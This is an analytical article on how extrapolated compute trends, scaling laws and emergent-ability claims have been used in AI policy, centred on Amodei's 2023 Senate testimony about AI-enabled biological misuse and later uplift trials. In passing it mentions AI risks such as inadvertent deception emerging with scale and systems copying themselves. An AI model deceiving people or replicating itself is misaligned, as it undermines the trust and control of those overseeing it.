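# How extrapolated machine learning curves became premises in AI policy arguments

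## The research curves and what extrapolating them assumes

Since 2018, machine learning researchers have published curves in which some property of AI systems changes regularly with time or with scale. Some track the computation used to train a model, others how well a model predicts text, and others the length of the tasks it can complete. Governments, legislators and AI companies have extended these curves into the future and cited the projections as reasons for laws, export controls and public warnings. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended rules of this kind, arguing that computation correlates with performance and, more loosely, with danger.

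Extrapolation means extending a fitted trend beyond the range of its data. It is a legitimate method. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it trains small ones first, fits a curve to their results and uses it to estimate how well the large one will predict text. That estimate is not enough for a policy argument, because legislators want to know whether the model will be dangerous, and when.

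### The kinds of curve

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of the sort AI chips perform. FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

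A curve of training compute over time plots models by date and by the FLOP used to train them. OpenAI published a well-known one in 2018, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Such a curve shows how much compute developers used, but on its own it doesn't measure how good the models were.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Technically, loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and training compute, but not to the date.

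Finally, some curves plot performance on tasks against scale or time. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score. Plots against scale led to reports of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Plots against time include those of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. All these curves look much alike on a slide, and people can switch from one to another in an argument without anybody noticing.

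### The scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for later work. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, guided the project. They trained language models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. When compute was used optimally, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore reduces loss by about 11%, whatever its starting value. Doubling the number of parameters reduced it by about 5%.

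Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curves at the top of their range, but wrote that the curves must eventually flatten, because text is never perfectly predictable and so no model can reach zero loss. They estimated that the trend would fail at around 10,000 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten, where their law for compute and their law for data contradicted each other. That amount of compute looked remote in 2020, but two years later DeepMind had trained models with most of it.

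Those models appear in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which built the floor into the formula. The team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

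Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to adjust it takes about four more.

### A worked example

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the output of about 3,100 A100 chips running for a week at full rated speed. The size penalty of 0.083, the data penalty of 0.163 and the floor of 1.69 add up to a loss of 1.94.

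If compute increases tenfold and the increase is divided evenly between size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the model grows to 221 billion parameters and its training data to 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.86. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by 0.07, just under 4%. At a loss of 1.94, the smaller model gives the correct next token a probability of 14.4% on (geometric) average, while the larger model gives it 15.5%.

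The formula cannot show whether that gap is large in practice, because nothing in it refers to chemistry, programming or persuasion. Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher gives some idea of how much performance can differ across a gap this size. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens and used about as much compute as Chinchilla. The formula puts its loss at 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Nobody could have worked out from those two losses how the models would compare on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

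### How researchers corrected the fits

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla after finding that Kaplan and colleagues had given developers bad advice. Kaplan's team had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers built larger and larger models but still trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team traced the mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of training steps over time. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all models, which made short training runs look less effective than they were. Many of the models had also been very small. After correcting for these problems, Hoffmann's team found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, and Chinchilla supported this by outperforming a model four times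 its size. Kaplan's power law had fitted the data closely over many orders of magnitude, but developers who relied on it still misdirected two years of spending.

Hoffmann's own formula then needed correcting. The team had estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways, and the formula came from the third. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They lacked the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published values fitted those points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting software had also stopped before it reached the best answer, because it averaged errors where it should have summed them. Hoffmann's team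 confirmed the second error.

One sign of the error was visible in the 2022 paper, which gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one of its exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would take some 600,000 training runs, whereas the 2022 team had a few hundred. The faulty formula also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the paper's other two methods agreed with that figure. The refitted formula gives about 20 too, so the correction did not change the practical advice.

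The forecasts changed more. The refit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The table compares the two versions, with each increase in compute split evenly between model size and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' published values | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
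| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The columns differ by only a few hundredths, but near the flat end of a curve, a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.85 would take about 18 times Chinchilla's compute under the published values and several thousand times under the refit. The refit's estimate is fragile because 1.85 is close to the refitted floor, which has a standard error of 0.03.

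Even with better software, curves that fit the same data similarly well can diverge widely when extrapolated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training runs, including one from Besiroglu and colleagues, and fitted Hoffmann's equation by the usual procedure. They then searched for other parameter values that fit the same data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. A more thorough search for the best fit generally narrowed the spread, but does not necessarily eliminate it. On an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

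A 300-fold increase in compute is near enough to matter for policy, because at fourfold growth a year it takes about four years. At the same rate, a 14- to 146-fold disagreement over compute shifts the date at which a model reaches the target by about two to three and a half years.

### From loss to what a model can do

Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which inventions produced it. Researchers have since studied how far scaling laws can predict scores on tasks, and they disagree.

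The most discouraging count comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small choices in the set-up also affected the results. Common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, and changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better methods may make performance on more tasks predictable.

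Test scores are hard to predict from loss partly because a multiple-choice question is marked right or wrong according to which answer the model ranks first, and average loss over ordinary text does not measure that ranking. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula can describe all the shapes that task curves take. It instead uses a neural network trained on the records of other models, which predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 points, compared with 3.6 for a conventional curve.

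Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The Apple team fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss. On twelve popular benchmarks, curves fitted to smaller models predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

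This is good evidence that engineers can forecast scores, and it may conflict less than it seems to with the count of 39%. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed for this test and did not extrapolate far. They also left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because such results were too noisy. That last condition matters for policy because the method needs an ability that small models already show to some degree, and legislators often worry about abilities that no model has shown yet.

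A curve fitted this year may not hold next year. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores from about 7,000 models to estimate how well the best ones do at a given level of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models described later ones well. In mathematics, however, newer models kept beating the curve at the same compute, which counts against using a fixed number of FLOP to stand for a fixed level of ability. The main test stayed within the range of compute already observed, so it shows that a curve can be stable over time, but not that it holds at higher levels of compute.

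### The chain a policy argument needs

To get from these curves to a law or a warning, an argument has to claim the following, whether or not it spells them all out:

1. Training compute will keep growing.
2. Loss will keep falling as compute grows.
3. Lower loss will bring a named ability, such as finding flaws in software.
4. That ability will bring a named harm, such as attacks on power grids.
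5. All this will happen by a certain date.

Scaling-law research accurately measured how loss fell within the range of its experiments, but it took the growth of compute as given. Past growth is well documented, but future growth depends on money, the supply of chips and the difficulty of running so many of them together. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that an analysis of OpenAI's 2018 data projected that the trend would end between 2022 and 2028, and that a repeat of the analysis in 2022 moved the end to between 2030 and 2040. Data may also run short. The same article cites an estimate that language models will have used up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

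Evidence partly supports the step from loss to ability, most strongly for familiar benchmarks and a fixed training recipe. None of the scaling research measured the step from ability to large-scale harm. The closest the Hoffmann paper came to testing for harm was a check for toxic language in 25,000 text samples from each of two models, Chinchilla and Gopher. The difference was negligible, but insults in random samples are little evidence of the risk from weapons or cyberattacks. Estimating those dangers requires separate research into how somebody would use an ability and what would stop them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judged the resulting estimates "still highly unreliable".

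Scaling laws don't include dates, so forecasters usually get them by combining a loss curve with a compute trend. If compute grows fourfold a year, the tenfold increase in the worked example takes about 20 months. A forecast that ignores algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, will tend to come out too late. One estimate in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is that this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Forecasts made without a formula have also been too late. A panel of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022.

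How much of the chain has to hold depends on what the policy does. Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" (a measurable stand-in) for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. They still favour using it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, because the tests can then check for capabilities directly. A rule that set a model's final safety measures by its FLOP count would have no such check, and neither would an argument that a country must act before a particular year.

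## Anthropic's testimony to Congress and the compute trend line

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. His case for urgency began with the growth of computing power, which he had helped measure at OpenAI five years earlier.

### The 2018 trend line

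Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published that measurement in a blog post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They chose 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. These ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. Where they could, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the model and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough to measure 300,000-fold growth.

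On the best-fitting line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, as under Moore's law (the old rule of thumb for progress in chips), it would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period the line covers.

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" acknowledged that "past trends are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue." But it cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop soon, because the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It concluded that work on safety and malicious use should start at once. In a later addendum, OpenAI also suggested more public money for academic AI research, which was becoming expensive. Neither recommendation depended much on exactly how fast compute was growing.

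Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) asked how long compute could keep growing at that rate. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and a developer would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to the trend line.

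In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Google's rental prices for AI chips to calculate the cost of a model that kept to the trend. Such a model would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021, some $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still have passed US GDP in May 2027. The supply of chips was also a limit, since by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

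They were right about that. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The 2018 line, as Lohn and Musser extended it, passes that amount in about September 2022 and is about a thousand times higher by July 2025.

Their advice has held up less well. They expected compute to grow more slowly and developers to rely more on better algorithms, so they urged policymakers to invest in talent rather than just outspend rivals on compute. But according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, scale still accounts for most of AI's progress, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That growth is well below the trend's earlier rate but still very fast.

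*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation for why OpenAI's line was so steep. It covered 123 systems and found two trends where OpenAI had fitted one. The compute used to train ordinary models doubled about every six months. Around late 2015, large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest, and compute for these models doubled only about every ten months. A single line fitted from small academic models to the first large corporate models treats a one-off jump in budgets as part of a steady growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues were not sure of this division. They had picked the large-scale group partly by intuition, it contained only 16 models, and its doubling time could have been anything from 8 to 17 months.

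The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters over a period as short as three years.

| Estimate | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1,500x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models | 72 systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x | 80x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 16 systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x | 12x |
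| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5x | 120x |

### Three growth rates in the Senate testimony

When Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, the evidence for rapid growth in compute was strong, but the evidence for the 2018 rate was not. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told the senators that AI progress was "predictable" and that the factors behind it were unlikely to slow down soon. He wrote that one could roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each but did not multiply the rates together.

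| | Amodei's figure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2x to 5x a year | 2x | 5x |
| Speed of chips | 2x every one to two years | 1.4x | 2x |
| Algorithms | 2x a year | 2x | 2x |
| Combined, one year | | 5.7x | 20x |
| Combined, two years | | 32x | 400x |
| Combined, three years | | 180x | 8,000x |

Over the two to three years that Amodei asked Congress to plan for, the combined growth is therefore somewhere between about 30-fold and 8,000-fold.

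The separate rates were reasonable. Together, the number and speed of chips imply that compute grows between 2.8x and 10x a year. The top of that range is OpenAI's 2018 rate, the bottom is close to the slowest estimate from Sevilla and colleagues, and Epoch AI's figure of 5x falls in between. Algorithms are harder to check because their rate of improvement depends on the task. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 17 months, or 1.6x a year, while translation had a 61-fold saving in three years, or nearly 4x a year. Amodei's doubling is a fair middle value. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* points out a source of growth that his list omitted, which is that developers have also trained models for longer. But if compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 2x, the total is 10x a year, or between 100-fold and 1,000-fold over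 Amodei's period. The testimony held up well as a forecast of what would go into AI systems.

Although the range is wide, every number in it supports Amodei's policy advice to "skate to where the puck is going." Even at the low end, the models of 2025 would have about 30 times the effective compute of those of 2023, so rules written around the weaknesses of 2023 chatbots would soon be outdated.

The compute trend line cannot establish when a dangerous ability will arrive. If the ability needed 1,000 times the effective compute of a 2023 model, it would arrive after two years and four months at the highest growth rate and after four years at the lowest. Nobody knew whether the right multiple was 1,000 or 10, or whether more compute would be enough at all.

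Amodei's measure of a model's "power or intelligence" multiplies together what developers put into it. If intelligence is defined this way, it grows 20-fold a year by definition, but that growth doesn't establish what a model can do. Even the scaling laws predict only that more compute will lower the loss, not that a model will gain any particular skill. To show that abilities do follow, Amodei pointed out that two years earlier people had considered the idea of an AI telling a good joke absurd, whereas chatbots now did so frequently. This is a good example of rapid progress, but an odd choice for showing that progress is predictable, since by this account people had not expected it.

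Amodei also wrote that he had been among the first to document "this trend of smooth, rapid improvement", at OpenAI in 2018, and had since seen it "borne out many times". *AI and compute* documented growth in compute, not ability. Larger models had kept improving, but the growth rate in the post had not held. Amodei did not mention this, so the senators had no way of telling that 10x a year, the 2018 finding, had become the upper end of a range.

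Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, drew a stronger conclusion from the three factors. He said in his opening remarks that the most severe biological dangers might be less than two years away, because the quantity of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms were accelerating the pace of development (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He called it "an inexorable flow of development". But Amodei's rates were constant. They describe fast, steady exponential growth, which is not a reason for the date to move closer.

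### From growth to biological misuse

Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Amodei explained that some steps needed to cause harm rely on knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google and takes specialised expertise. The team found that current models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all of them.

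This extrapolation differed from the one in *AI and compute*, where Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to 15 points. For biology, Amodei gave the senators one finding about one generation of models. He described it "at a very coarse level of detail" for security reasons and offered private briefings. There was no series of scores to extend, and no estimate of how much more compute would make unreliable answers reliable. The growth rates made it plausible that models would improve a great deal in that time, but the claim that this would close every gap was a judgement by Anthropic and its advisers. They may have been well placed to make it, but the word "straightforward" made it sound like a calculation.

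The written forecast was nonetheless careful. It described a "substantial risk" rather than an expected outcome, concerned AI systems' future capabilities rather than whether an attack would happen, and applied only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

In his opening statement at the hearing, Amodei repeated the forecast almost word for word but left out the condition about guardrails. Later, answering Blumenthal, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in two to three years". Near the end, to focus people's minds, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to target, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

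Journalists mostly kept the "could" and the date. The opening statement had omitted the condition, so reporters in the room had little chance of hearing it. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, reported that Amodei feared this use of AI "in as little as two years", giving only the near end of the range. In *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*, Kasperowicz (2023) wrote for Fox News that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for bioweapons attacks. The Washington Times (2023) was less cautious and reported a warning that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons.

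The missing condition also matters for judging the forecast. Anthropic and other companies put safeguards on their models, so the absence of such an attack would not show that Amodei was wrong. The useful evidence comes from tests of how much a model helps people when its safeguards are off or do not interfere.

### What later tests found

Two studies appeared in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the RAND think tank, compared plans for a fictional attack by small teams, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans for viability and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts'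 accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Both studies tested models from 2023, which Amodei had called incomplete and unreliable. Their results could not show what models would do in 2025 or 2026, although some readers took them as a rebuttal of the testimony. The studies were also too small to rule out a modest effect, but they gave the public its first proper baseline, which was low.

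The next evidence came in May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help. In one of Anthropic's own trials, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a written plan as people with only the internet. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with one of its models.

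These decisions fall within the two to three years Amodei forecast, and they are the best evidence for his forecast. But "could not rule out" is much weaker than "able to fill in all the missing pieces". Anthropic also made the forecast, set the threshold and judged the results itself, although it had a commercial reason not to find its own product dangerous.

The outside assessments available by 2026 were mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, noted that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested laboratory work instead of written plans. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. The core tasks were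 completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The results conflict less than they seem to. A model can greatly improve a written plan without giving a beginner the practical skill to carry it out, and the 2023 testimony was mainly about missing knowledge. The forecast looks roughly right about knowledge, in both direction and timing. The public evidence from mid-2025 models shows that AI had not supplied everything an untrained attacker lacks. But those models were a year old when Amodei's three years ended in July 2026, and a year is a long time at the growth rates in his testimony, so the trial does not settle what the strongest models could do by then.

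### Bengio's argument from surprise

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, testified beside Amodei and was similarly alarmed, but for nearly the opposite reason. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, wrote that the jump in ability from combining known methods with large-scale data and computing had been "unexpected and concerning" for him and many others. He had once expected human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century, but now expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. Because society would probably need more than five years to prepare, he thought the short end of that range justified acting at once.

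Amodei asked senators to act because experts could see what was coming. Bengio also asked them to act, but his reason was that experts had failed to foresee recent progress. His argument doesn't depend on a trend continuing, but it does need some reason to expect the next forecasting error to be in the same direction. Bengio's was that progress had repeatedly beaten expectations over the previous decade. That record is suggestive, but forecasters correct for such patterns, as Bengio had just done by bringing his dates forward. After that correction, progress could as easily be slower than expected as faster.

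The two accounts are compatible if compute and loss grow smoothly while particular abilities appear without warning, which is roughly what Kaplan and colleagues had suggested in 2020. Bengio also used the trend, but more loosely. Blumenthal had remarked that all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, which merged two forecasts about different things and kept the nearest date. Bengio replied that it could be a few years or a couple of decades. "Research is impossible to predict," he said, but following the trend was "very concerning". Amodei put the risks from truly autonomous models further off than the biological ones.

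### What the witnesses asked for

Amodei made three requests, which depended on the curve to very different degrees. The first was to secure the supply chain for AI, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers. That request depends heavily on the claim that chips drive progress, because keeping chips from an adversary achieves little if better algorithms can easily replace them. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, Amodei also used the forecast as a deadline. He said moving production to the United States might take five to seven years, while some of the "very scary applications" were two to three years away.

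Amodei's second request was for mandatory safety tests, during training and before release. He used the compute trend only to argue that the tests were urgent. A test shows directly whether a model has a dangerous ability, so a testing law would be useful whether compute grew 6x a year or 20x, and the results would correct forecasts that were too high or too low. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

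Third, he asked Congress to fund research on measurement, especially at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He wrote that it was hard to know all of a model's bad behaviours without releasing it widely, and told the senators that "without such testing, we're blind". This is hard to reconcile with the opening claim that progress is predictable, because there would be much less to measure if a model's compute were enough to predict its abilities.

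Bengio's list was longer and included licences for companies, limits on access to the most capable models, an international treaty and research into defences against rogue AI. Only one item used the curve's units. He wanted developers to register any advanced model trained with more than a specified amount of compute, but he didn't name the amount. Most of the other items were precautions against not knowing the date, and he asked for an agency because no legislature could write every necessary rule in advance. The third witness, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, made a proposal that would make sense at any rate of growth. He wanted regulators to remove from the market any system that broke certain rules, such as by copying itself or helping terrorists to build biological weapons.

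Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave Congress a broader forecast with a shorter deadline on 25 June 2025. He told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026, 18 months away. Clark wanted strong controls on exports of advanced chips to China and more federal capacity to test models for national security risks. As in 2023, only the case for export controls depended on the premise that compute decides who leads. But Amodei had named an ability that researchers could look for, whereas "transformative" has no agreed test, so a committee that acted on Clark's date would find it hard to say afterwards whether the forecast had been right.

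Congress did not pass the testing law within the time Amodei had said it had. In June 2026, Anthropic was again asking Congress to require developers to test their frontier models, this time with fines tied to global revenue and independent evaluators to review the findings (Quartz, 2026). Amodei compared AI to cars and aircraft, as he had in 2023.

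## The dispute over emergent abilities in language models

In Senate testimony, Amodei said that AI progress was predictable, while Bengio said it had surprised him. Researchers were having a similar argument about language models' test scores. In 2022, a team mostly from Google reported that some abilities appear suddenly in language models, at a scale nobody foresaw. The following April, three Stanford researchers replied that many of these jumps came from how people had scored the tests.

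### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They mostly gathered results that others had published and plotted each model's score against its training compute. In the cases they called emergent, scores stayed near the level of random guessing as compute grew, then rose well above it.

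"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" shows eight cases of emergence in its main figure, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla model families. In each case the prompt contained at most a few worked examples, and the models had no special training for the task. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and LaMDA models until 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

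Some techniques for using a model also worked only in models trained with enough compute. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On mathematical word problems, this worked better than answering directly only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

Two members of the team sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests, by hand to see how common the pattern was. Scores jumped on 67 tasks, rose smoothly on 58 and stayed at chance for every model on 45. The other 40 fitted none of these descriptions, in some cases because the results were too noisy. Jason Wei then published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. The total depends on what counts as one ability, because the list counts 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. It also includes the 67 BIG-Bench tasks and 19 other individual tasks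 and prompting methods.

The definition contains two claims, which the Stanford critics later named sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present over a small range of scale. Unpredictability means that nobody could have worked out that scale from the results of smaller models. An ability can have one property without the other. The difference matters to a government because it has time to prepare for a sharp jump that researchers can forecast, but may not have time to prepare for a gradual change that nobody predicted.

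The best example of unpredictability in the 2022 paper is a language test called Word in Context. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on it. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, which kept the same general design and used about eight times as much compute. More scale was enough to improve on the flat curve that experts had interpreted as a limit of the method.

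Wei and colleagues thought that the scale at which an ability emerges could vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, despite having more parameters and training compute. Better training data may explain this. The amount of compute at which an ability first appears is therefore specific to a family of models, and later developers may need less. They also warned that risks, such as inadvertent deception, could emerge in the same way as abilities.

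### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a model's loss falls smoothly with scale, as the scaling laws describe. The probability p that it gets a single token right then rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss) for that token. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, and the probability of that is p^L if the answer has L tokens and errors are independent.

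The table shows what this does to an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The second and third columns score the same answers. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row on, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero until p is well above 0.7 and then rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the curves from this simple model look much like the published ones.

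Small tests make the effect stronger. A model with a 60% chance of getting each token right gets about 0.6% of ten-token answers completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 55% chance of scoring zero, so it would probably look the same on a plot as a model that cannot do the task at all.

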